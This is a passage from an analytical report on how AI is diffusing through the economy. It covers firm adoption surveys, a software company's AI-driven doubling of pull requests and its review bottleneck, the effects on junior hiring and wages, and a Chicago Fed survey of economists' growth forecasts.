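Epoch AI acknowledges that it is comparing individuals with households, and that consumer electronics may be the wrong comparison. A more serious problem is that an electricity connection required wiring and a monthly bill, while most people use ChatGPT free. In April 2025 only 20 million of its 500 million users (4%) paid for it, down from about 5.5% in January 2024. Trying a free website is a much smaller commitment than wiring a house, let alone rebuilding a factory.

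Still, the average user seems to be doing more with AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October 2024 that the company's systems were processing 50 times as much text as about a year earlier. The number of users had at most about tripled, so use per person may have risen up to 20-fold. Some of that increase could come from longer answers.

### Access, frequent use and reorganised work

Surveys give very different figures for AI use because some count anyone who has tried it and others measure how much work AI does. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) measures use in programming directly, with a classifier trained to recognise AI-written code in the work of 170,000 developers. The table compares this estimate with survey results, which are for the United States except for the figure from the consulting firm McKinsey's own survey.

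| What the figure measures | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI, in McKinsey's survey | 88% | November 2025 |
| Workers who have ever used AI at work | 50% | Late 2025 |
| Python functions that AI wrote | 29% | 2025 |
| Firms that use AI, in the Census Bureau's survey | About 17% | March 2026 |
| Workers who use AI every day | 13% | Late 2025 |
| Work hours that generative AI assists | 5.7% | End of 2025 |

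The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American firms, most of them small, while McKinsey's sample contains many large corporations. Baily and colleagues think this explains much of the gap between the Census figure of 17% and McKinsey's 88%. Suppose a town has nine shops with ten employees each and one company with 900. If only the company uses AI, 10% of the town's firms use it, but that company employs 91% of the workers. The Census figure is therefore a poor guide to how many people work with AI.

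The longer trend is hard to read because the Census Bureau changed its question in late 2025. It used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services, and it now asks about use in any business function. Joining the two series would make the change in wording look like a burst of adoption. Under the new question, the share of firms using AI rose four percentage points in eight months to reach 22%, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. At that pace it would pass 50% in early 2031, though adoption often speeds up midway.

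Both sides can find support in these figures. Adoption was very fast, with half of all workers having tried AI at work within about three years of ChatGPT's launch. But only about a quarter of those workers used it daily, and AI assisted with less than 6% of work hours. A worker who asks a chatbot to polish an email counts as a user, even though their job hasn't changed.

No regular survey measures how far firms have reorganised work around AI, but McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* offers indirect evidence. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% were expanding their use of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), up from 27% a year earlier. Yet the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. If agents were already raising profits at many firms, that share should have grown. However, it counts small and large effects equally,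 and new agents may cost money for a year or more before they save any.

### A company that tried to double its output

The most detailed evidence on how long reorganisation takes comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer each month. (A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for others to check before it becomes part of the product.) *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

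The company had almost none of the usual obstacles. It paid for AI coding tools without limits on use, encouraged experiments and already sold products with AI features. Even so, it didn't reach the target until the tenth month, when the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

The announcement itself changed little. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, kept growing as they used it more, and had roughly doubled after nine months. Some of that increase could reflect better models or company-wide changes, so He and colleagues compared developers within the same months and estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate could have been due to chance. He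 and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. AI fairly clearly raised the number of pull requests, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. AI raised output by 44% in projects that the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This difference is what one would expect if old systems are harder to adapt, but the newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

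Reviewing the code became the new bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

If the percentages and the 3.1-fold growth start from the same period, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. So the company kept up partly by deciding that much of its code no longer needed human review.

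That decision has caused no obvious harm so far. Developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes. But these measures would miss faults that appear months later and code that becomes harder to maintain. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months, so the tool's cost per pull request increased more than tenfold.

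Other programmers have dropped human review more completely. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had received no review or comment from anyone else. How much review slows adoption therefore depends partly on how much risk an organisation will accept. A hobby project can skip review, but a bank that skipped it for its payment system might have to explain why to a regulator.

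He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because few companies have such favourable conditions. The results are also evidence against the strongest claims about slow diffusion. A company with decade-old software changed how it writes and checks code within a year, much faster than factories adopted separate motors. Output didn't show the initial dip that the J-curve would suggest, though the count of pull requests leaves out the time developers spent on other work.

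### From written code to software that people use

Developers can submit more pull requests without finishing more products. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the effect of AI on more than 100,000 developers who use the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

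The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a finished version that people can install.

| Measure of output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
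| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at every stage from code to product. Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The first and last rows exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because AI may need more lines of code than a person to do the same thing, and a release may contain more new features than it used to.

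Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that comes later. At that elasticity, if coding and all other work counted equally, infinitely productive coding would raise output by only 26%. This calculation is simpler than their model, which has more stages.

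Better coding tools have not removed the bottleneck between writing code and releasing it. Autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, or almost 3% more releases for each 10% increase in commits. With all three generations of tools, that figure was less than 2%. If this pattern continues, a new model that only writes code faster will increase releases very little. A model that can also test the product, find its faults and persuade a cautious manager to launch it could increase them much more.

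Even released software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has grown sharply in two of them and slightly in a third, but the total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attracts almost no users. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use, which can be valuable with only 20 users, so the benefits of AI could be larger than these results suggest.

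The data cannot show whether the extra apps are poor or people just haven't found them yet. If the apps are poor, better AI could help by making better ones. It would help less if people haven't found them, because people have only so much time to try new software, and more apps means more competition for that time.

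## What has happened to jobs, and why effects may come late

The number of workers a firm needs is its sales divided by its output per worker. AI can raise both, so a firm that gets more work out of each employee does not necessarily need fewer people.

### From saved time to lost jobs

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each make one unit a day, and AI raises output per worker by 30%. If sales stay at 100 units a day, the firm needs 100/1.3, or about 77 people, which is 23% fewer. If sales also rise by 30%, it still needs all 100.

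Whether sales rise that much depends on how far the price falls and how customers respond. If wages are the firm's only cost and it passes on the whole saving, its price falls by 23%. If wages are half its costs, the price falls by less than 12%, but customers must still buy 30% more to keep everyone in work. People might order that much more software, but they are unlikely to file 30% more tax returns. The firm could also take the extra sales from competitors, but then workers at those competitors would lose their jobs instead.

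Few jobs have seen a gain as large as 30%, because a job is a bundle of tasks and AI speeds up only some of them. If a support worker spends 40% of the day writing replies and AI halves that time, it frees a fifth of the day. A call centre with 50 such workers could manage with 40, but a shop with only one would still need that worker. If AI saved 30% of the time in the 5.7% of American work hours it assisted at the end of 2025, it saved less than 2% of all work hours in the country.

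Firms that need fewer people often start by hiring fewer. When a firm dismisses people, it spends money and loses know-how, and a manager who is unsure about AI can end a hiring freeze more easily than rebuild a team. If 10% of the staff leave each year and the firm replaces nobody, it shrinks by 23% in about two and a half years without dismissing anyone. This hurts people outside the firm, who find no openings.

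Many people who cannot find the work they want take other work. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a bar counts as employed, and someone who stops looking for work does not count as unemployed. Displacement may therefore take time to show up in the unemployment rate. It can show up much sooner in freelance work, because a client can just stop placing orders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research on one online platform, where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

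### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of an effect on employment comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of ADP's clients. They rank occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much a language model could help with their tasks, and divide them into five groups.

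Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The first version of the paper, from August 2025, reported a 13% decline using a different calculation. The current method gives a gap of 15% for that time.

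Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Young workers in exposed jobs have not been leaving unusually often, so the gap comes from reduced hiring. It is largest in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Young people's employment has been flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do tasks themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the textbook knowledge beginners bring, while experienced workers know things nobody has written down.

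Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect would amount to only about 1% of jobs at these firms, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample and only some of them work in exposed occupations. Total employment at the firms rose by about 6% over the period. National job totals can therefore be healthy even when new programmers are having a hard time.

The comparison cannot show that AI is the cause, because exposed occupations differ in other ways, such as employing more graduates. Young people's employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but by only 9 after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. That adjustment may remove the effect of a separate cause, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, but it may also remove part of AI's own effect if AI is best at what colleges teach.

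Exposed occupations also boomed early in the pandemic, so some later decline was likely. Relative to the least exposed occupations, they gained about 13 points by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. They had lost the whole pandemic gain by November 2022, and the other 17 points of decline came afterwards, so a return to normal does not explain those 17 points.

A more serious problem is that the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment growth in the most exposed fifth lagged the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP sample. In the Census Bureau's national American Community Survey, the difference was 2 points, an estimate consistent with no difference. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. The ADP clients in the sample are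 larger than the average firm, so some young people may have found similar jobs at small firms that the sample misses.

### Firms with and without AI

If AI is causing the decline, it should be larger at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested this in Denmark by linking survey answers to official records of pay and hours. Their late-2024 survey covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, such as accounting, customer support and software development. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's launch.

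The average effects on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the fall. Hiring and departures at these workplaces, including those of young workers, changed in the same way as elsewhere.

The work itself did change. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. At workplaces with AI programmes, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Adopters were also more likely to have changed occupation, often to a better-paid one.

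These results count against the simplest account, in which a firm introduces a chatbot and stops hiring juniors. They are weaker evidence about AI's total effect. The records end in December 2024, before more capable agents arrived. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, so the comparison was between more AI use and less. Comparing firms also misses any effect that reaches both groups. A firm without AI might stop hiring because it is losing customers to a rival that has it, or because it plans to buy AI next year.

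Humlum has also said that the firms spending the most on AI subscriptions are hiring the most, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026). But growing firms spend more on most things, so this does not show that AI creates jobs.

### Remote work

Many jobs that AI can help with are also jobs people can do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that this overlap has misled researchers. They use records of 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025.

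AI exposure, taken alone, predicts the decline in junior hiring well. An increase of two standard deviations in exposure is associated with a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. Suitability for remote work, taken alone, predicts a fall of the same size. When Lambert and Schindler included both in one analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI exposure shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

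Remote work could reduce junior hiring because managers find it harder to train and mentor beginners at a distance. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimates that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic, according to the business newsletter The Daily Upside. The timing also favours this explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. AI chatbots can't have started the decline, although they could have prolonged it.

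Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different result from payroll data. Adjusting for remote work only reduces their 18-point difference to 15 points. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could and found that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler use online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payroll data.

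AI and remote work affect mostly the same jobs, so separating their effects requires looking at the exceptions. Bank tellers and receptionists, for example, have fairly high AI exposure but can't work from home. Among occupations that can't be done remotely, young people's employment has grown more slowly where AI exposure is higher, which remote work does not easily explain. The evidence so far suggests that both causes may contribute to the decline, but there is no reliable way to tell how much each contributes. A comment in the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for detailed data on AI adoption at workplaces. The Danish study has such data, but only up to 2024.

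### Wages

*AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an analysis by Scott Davis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that employment had fallen by 1% in the most exposed tenth of American sectors since ChatGPT's release, while total employment had risen by about 2.5%. Yet average weekly wages in those sectors had risen by 8.5%, slightly more than the national 7.5%. If firms simply needed fewer workers in exposed jobs, pay in those jobs should have weakened.

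When firms stop hiring beginners, average wages can rise even if nobody gets a raise. If a team has eight experienced workers on $100,000 and two juniors on $50,000, the average is $90,000. If the juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises by 11%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reduced this problem by looking separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. They found only small differences in base pay between more and less exposed jobs. Their data exclude bonuses and shares, which are often large in exposed occupations.

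Davis also compared 205 occupations and found no overall link between AI exposure and wage growth. But the link varied with how much more an occupation pays experienced workers than beginners. Greater exposure went with slower wage growth in occupations that pay nothing extra for experience, and probably with slightly faster growth in those that pay the most extra, such as law and insurance underwriting. One would expect this if AI replaces beginners and helps experienced staff. However, the effects are small, since one standard deviation of exposure went with a difference in wage growth of less than 0.3 percentage points in either direction. Other changes in those occupations could also have produced the same pattern.

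Remote work complicates the wage evidence too. According to Temple University (2026), economist Joshua Mask of the university found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but he found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI.

### Graduates and the mix of occupations

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey to check whether graduates were having unusual trouble finding work in June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 who had not gone on to further study was 7.3%. Infobae reports that the summer rate was 6.3% in 2022 and 7.8% in 2024, so 2026 was not exceptional. The rate also had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but were not looking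 for one raised the rate by almost two percentage points but did not change the conclusion.

Fairlie and Wu show that graduate unemployment is especially high in summer. Among Americans aged 20 to 24 with a bachelor's degree, it rose from 4.4% in April 2025 to 9.3% in August. Comparing summers with summers avoids mistaking a seasonal rise for an effect of AI.

Their result is consistent with the payroll data, because the unemployment rate doesn't show which jobs people have. In the ADP sample, total employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed occupations offset most of the decline in exposed ones. Young people may be finding work, but less often in the occupations they trained for. Fairlie and Wu think that 2026 may be the first year in which enough people used AI at work for an effect to show up in the data, and that later graduates could fare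 worse.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, and takes this as a sign that AI is not the main cause. But people without degrees also hold jobs exposed to AI, such as customer service and reception work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had fallen in the most exposed occupations, including those that employ few graduates.

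A broader test is how quickly the mix of occupations is changing. *New research from Yale says that AI has not yet disrupted US employment*, by Skye Jacobs, describes a 2025 study by Martha Gimbel of Yale University's Budget Lab and three colleagues there and at the Brookings Institution. The study found that the mix had not changed unusually fast since ChatGPT's launch, compared with the periods after computers and the internet arrived. The personal finance site Money adds that the mix was already shifting in 2021, before ChatGPT's launch. This is good evidence against sudden, economy-wide displacement, but it can't detect a firm that employs fewer junior accountants and more senior ones, because both count as accountants. The eventual effect could also still be large, as it was when computers changed office work.

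### What the expert panel expects

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about hiring at the top 15 technology companies. Only 7% of their new hires had a year's experience or less, compared with 15% in both 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected the share to stay near 7%, reaching 7.8% by 2040. The median superforecaster expected 10% by then.

Some panel members thought AI would keep the share low. One argued that companies could use contractors and AI tools for junior work and employ mostly mid-level staff. Others pointed to the wider economy. These reasons lead to different forecasts, because a weak economy should eventually recover, whereas better AI could push the share towards zero. A median close to today's level may therefore combine forecasts of a recovery with forecasts of a further fall.

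Remote work alone does not easily explain the timing, since the share was still 15% in 2023, well after the pandemic had sent office workers home. But 15 companies in one industry are a narrow sample. The forecast also concerns a share of new hires, so if the companies tripled their hiring, a constant 7% would mean three times as many jobs for beginners.

### Signs that effects are arriving

Employment figures alone can't show whether the lag is over. In the example of the firm with 100 employees, employment stays the same whether AI has no effect or raises both output per worker and sales by 30%. Researchers also need to know output per worker and which firms use AI.

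| Measure | Effects are arriving if | The lag is lasting if |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring of young people | It falls most at firms that use AI heavily, including in jobs nobody can do from home | It changes equally at firms with and without AI |
| Dismissals | They rise in exposed jobs and reach experienced workers | They stay as rare in exposed jobs as in others |
| Pay | Starting pay in exposed jobs falls behind | Starting pay keeps pace |
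| Output per worker | It rises quickly in exposed industries, whether employment falls or sales grow | It hardly changes even as more firms buy AI |

Only the first row shows clear movement so far, and only half of the pattern is well established. Young people's employment has fallen behind in jobs exposed to AI, but the Danish study found no connection between the decline and firms' actual use of AI. Several other recent papers also compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that such comparisons can't easily separate AI's effect from whatever led a firm to adopt it. Repeating the Danish survey with 2026 data would be especially informative. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a California study that found suggestive early evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

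The latest national figures are hard to interpret. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4%, because 178,000 people left the labour force. They do not seem to have left because they believed no jobs were available, since ConsumerAffairs' *U.S. job market stalls in November as economy loses 6,000 jobs* (2026) reports that the number of people who had stopped looking for that reason fell by 120,000. Lower immigration and the retirement of baby boomers also mean that the economy may need almost no new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

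Employers added about 70,000 jobs a month in 2026, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2025, and investment in AI created work in factories and construction. But people who lose a job are taking longer to find another. In November, 28% of the unemployed had been out of work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share outside a recession since 1950, according to Infokava's *US jobs market unexpectedly stalls* (2026). Slow hiring with few dismissals is consistent with firms using AI to do the work of people who leave, but also with high interest rates making firms cautious.

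The industry figures are also inconclusive. Employment in finance, where much of the work is exposed to AI, has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November*. But employment in the information industry and in professional and business services, where much of the work is also exposed, changed little in November. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year, the smallest gain in almost six years, but that figure covers all workers, not only those whose work is exposed to AI.

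Samuel Tombs, an economist at the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, expects job growth to slow to 50,000 a month in the first half of 2027 because of AI and higher interest rates. The two causes should affect different occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that jobs sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. If the slowdown starts in call centres and accounting offices instead of on building sites, that would point to AI rather than interest rates.

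## Where the experts disagree

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over a decade run from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Forecasters can differ this much because they expect AI to have different capabilities, or because they expect the same capabilities to have different economic effects.

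The economist Tom Cunningham thinks economists and people close to the AI industry disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. He thinks they differ much less about how fast it will spread or how well its services can replace human ones. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects published estimates of the extra growth AI would bring, such as Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate of 1.5 percentage points a year. According to Asterisk's summary of the collection in *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), nearly all the economists expect less than 3 extra points a year, while people close to the AI industry expect much more, possibly as much as 30.

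In a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger and colleagues found instead that the economists they surveyed disagreed much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it would arrive. Coey also sees the dispute as economic, and attributes it largely to economists' belief that bottleneck tasks seriously limit growth.

Published forecasts are hard to use to settle this disagreement because many do not separate how capable AI will become from how large its effects will be. Someone who expects modest AI with large effects and someone who expects powerful AI with small effects could both estimate 1.5 extra points. Karger and colleagues asked about capability and effects separately.

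### The Chicago survey

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Karger and colleagues analysed answers from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Experts were offered $100 an hour, but only 147 (3%) of the 4,866 contacted finished it, and 26 of those did not meet the criteria for inclusion.

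The economists who took part were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. In a summary of the study, Karger and colleagues call them "leading economists", but only two came from the category for Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. The researchers gave extra weight to under-represented regions and levels of experience, which made the growth forecasts slightly more cautious. This weighting cannot correct for differences of opinion between economists who answered and those who did not, if they have the same experience and come from the same region.

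Participants assigned probabilities to nearly the same slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 that the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel considered. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It can do years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it.

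On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. AI experts gave the rapid scenario similar odds. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 5% to 20%, compared with 7% to 20% for economists.

Participants then forecast the economy, first based on their overall beliefs and again assuming each scenario in turn came true. The table gives the median forecasts for annual growth and for labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work.

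| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| The same, with rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| The same, with rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| The same, with rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

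The four groups' overall forecasts for growth in this decade are almost identical. Faster, Please! remarks that the divide between economists and technologists mostly vanishes once both have to forecast, "except where it matters most". The largest gap is in the forecasts for the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, where AI experts expect growth almost two percentage points higher than economists do. The AI experts' forecast of 5.3% is still far below the 15% or 30% that some people in the industry discuss.

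Labour force participation was about 62% in early 2026, and an ageing population would reduce it even without AI. Economists expected it to be about 59.2% in 2050 if AI progressed slowly, and a further 4.2 percentage points lower if AI progressed rapidly. That further drop is about 11 million people at today's population.

### Dividing up the uncertainty

Each person gave a low, a middle and a high forecast, with a 10% chance that the outcome would fall below the low figure and a 10% chance that it would exceed the high one. Karger and colleagues fitted one probability curve to the person's overall forecast and another to their forecast for the rapid scenario. From the two curves and the chance the person gave to rapid progress, they worked out the person's implied forecast for slow or moderate progress.

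They then pooled the curves. This is like drawing many growth rates, each time choosing a scenario according to its average probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve for that scenario. The resulting growth rates are widely spread. Variance measures this spread as the average squared distance from the mean, and a standard formula splits it into four parts.

| Source of variation in economists' forecasts | Growth, 2025–2029 | Growth, 2045–2049 | Participation, 2050 |
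|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Almost 84% of the variance in forecasts of growth this decade comes from economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts. Where economists disagree with each other, nearly all of the disagreement is about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. That typically puts an economist's forecast about 0.6 percentage points from the average, while disagreement about how likely each scenario is adds less than 0.1 points.

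AI experts showed the same pattern. In their forecasts of growth this decade, disagreement within scenarios accounted for 14.3% of the variance and disagreement about the scenarios for 0.5%. Karger and colleagues also split the economists at the median by the probability they gave rapid progress. The half that considered rapid progress more likely expected slightly higher growth, but the two halves' forecasts overlapped heavily.

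### Why the expected effect matters

The economists disagree a great deal about how fast AI will progress, though the 0.3% is easy to misread as agreement. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario a chance of less than 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. This disagreement has little influence on their growth forecasts because they don't expect rapid progress to raise growth by much.

Suppose one person gives rapid progress a 5% chance and another gives it a 50% chance, and both expect growth of 2.4% a year without it. The table shows the average growth each should expect, for different growth rates under rapid progress.

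| Chance of rapid progress | If it means 3.3% growth | If it means 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 8.7% |

Two people who disagree tenfold about the probability of rapid AI progress will have almost the same growth forecast if rapid progress means 3.3% growth, but their forecasts will differ by nearly six percentage points if it means 15%.

The effect is even stronger in the variance, because of the squaring:

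variance from disagreement about scenarios = variance of the probabilities × (extra growth from rapid progress)²

The surveyed economists expected rapid progress to add about one point to growth in this decade. If they had expected it to add 12.6 points, as in the table's last column, the 0.3 would grow about 160-fold, to almost 50. It would then exceed the 16.1 for disagreement within scenarios, unless that grew as well. So the survey could have supported Cunningham's diagnosis even if the economists had disagreed about AI no more than they did.

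In an invented example in the paper's appendix, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, while the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are then accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within them for only 3.1%.

### Limits of the survey

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that people may have imagined different AI when they read the same scenario. Suppose one economist pictures brilliant software and clumsy robots, while another pictures robots that can build houses. If the second expects more growth, the calculation treats their disagreement about AI as one about economics. The researchers think the problem is small because participants who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in software and slower progress in robotics. People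 could also differ about how far AI would exceed a scenario's minimum.

The survey displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept forecasts close to past growth. The sample may also have missed people with the most extreme views, and the method reduced the influence of those it included. When pooling the forecasts, Karger and colleagues capped growth at 10% to keep a few outliers from dominating the variance, so a forecast of 15% counted as 10%. They also had to drop between 11% and 21% of economists' answers, depending on the question, because the numbers were inconsistent with each other.

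Timing is probably a bigger problem than any of these. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the earlier growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029. Even an economist who expects AI to transform the economy might forecast ordinary growth for the years before the AI is ready.

The forecast for 2045 to 2049 doesn't have this problem, but it has another. Two economists who both assume slow progress up to 2030 may disagree about the next 15 years, with one expecting AI to stall and the other expecting it to surpass people by 2040. Their growth forecasts will differ because they expect different AI, yet the calculation again counts the difference as economic. The share of disagreement that is about capability must therefore be larger than 0.3%, but we can't tell from these data how much larger.

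The median forecasts are more convincing than the breakdown of the variance. When economists assumed that AI would surpass people at most tasks, including physical ones, by 2030, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was still only 3.5% a year. By then firms would have had 15 years or more to put such AI to use.

### Whether both diagnoses can be right

Cunningham compares economists with people in the AI industry, while the Chicago calculation mostly compares economists with one another, so both explanations could be right. Economists as a group might be more cautious than the industry about AI's future and still disagree among themselves about AI's effects.

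But the survey also bears on Cunningham's comparison, because it suggests that economists and the industry disagree about more than how capable AI will become. Even when economists suppose that very capable AI exists, they don't forecast very fast growth. The industry's boldest forecasters may have still more powerful AI in mind than the rapid scenario describes, although that scenario already has AI doing years of research in days.

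The table above suggests a better answer. Its top left corner could represent an economist who sees a 5% chance of rapid progress and expects 3.3% growth if it happens. Its bottom right corner could represent an industry insider who sees a 50% chance and expects 15% growth. Overall, the economist expects 2.4% growth and the insider 8.7%. The insider's 15% is close to the 15.4% in Anthropic's extreme scenario, which Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) lists alongside a modest 2.4% and a substantial 5.4%.

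If the insider persuades the economist about either the speed of AI progress or its effects, but not both, the economist's forecast rises by only about half a point. The economist needs to convince the insider on just one of these points to bring the insider's forecast down to about 3%. Which disagreement is the main one therefore has no single answer, because how much each matters depends on the starting forecast. Each accounts for little of the gap when starting from the economist's forecast, but about nine-tenths of it when starting from the insider's.

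Real forecasters also combine the two beliefs in unexpected ways. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of Mechanize, expect human-level AI in 2045 or later and doubt that an intelligence explosion is plausible. Yet they are convinced that the economy will eventually double every year or two. They are more cautious about AI than many in the industry, but they expect it to have far larger effects than most economists do.

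### Two attempts to reach agreement

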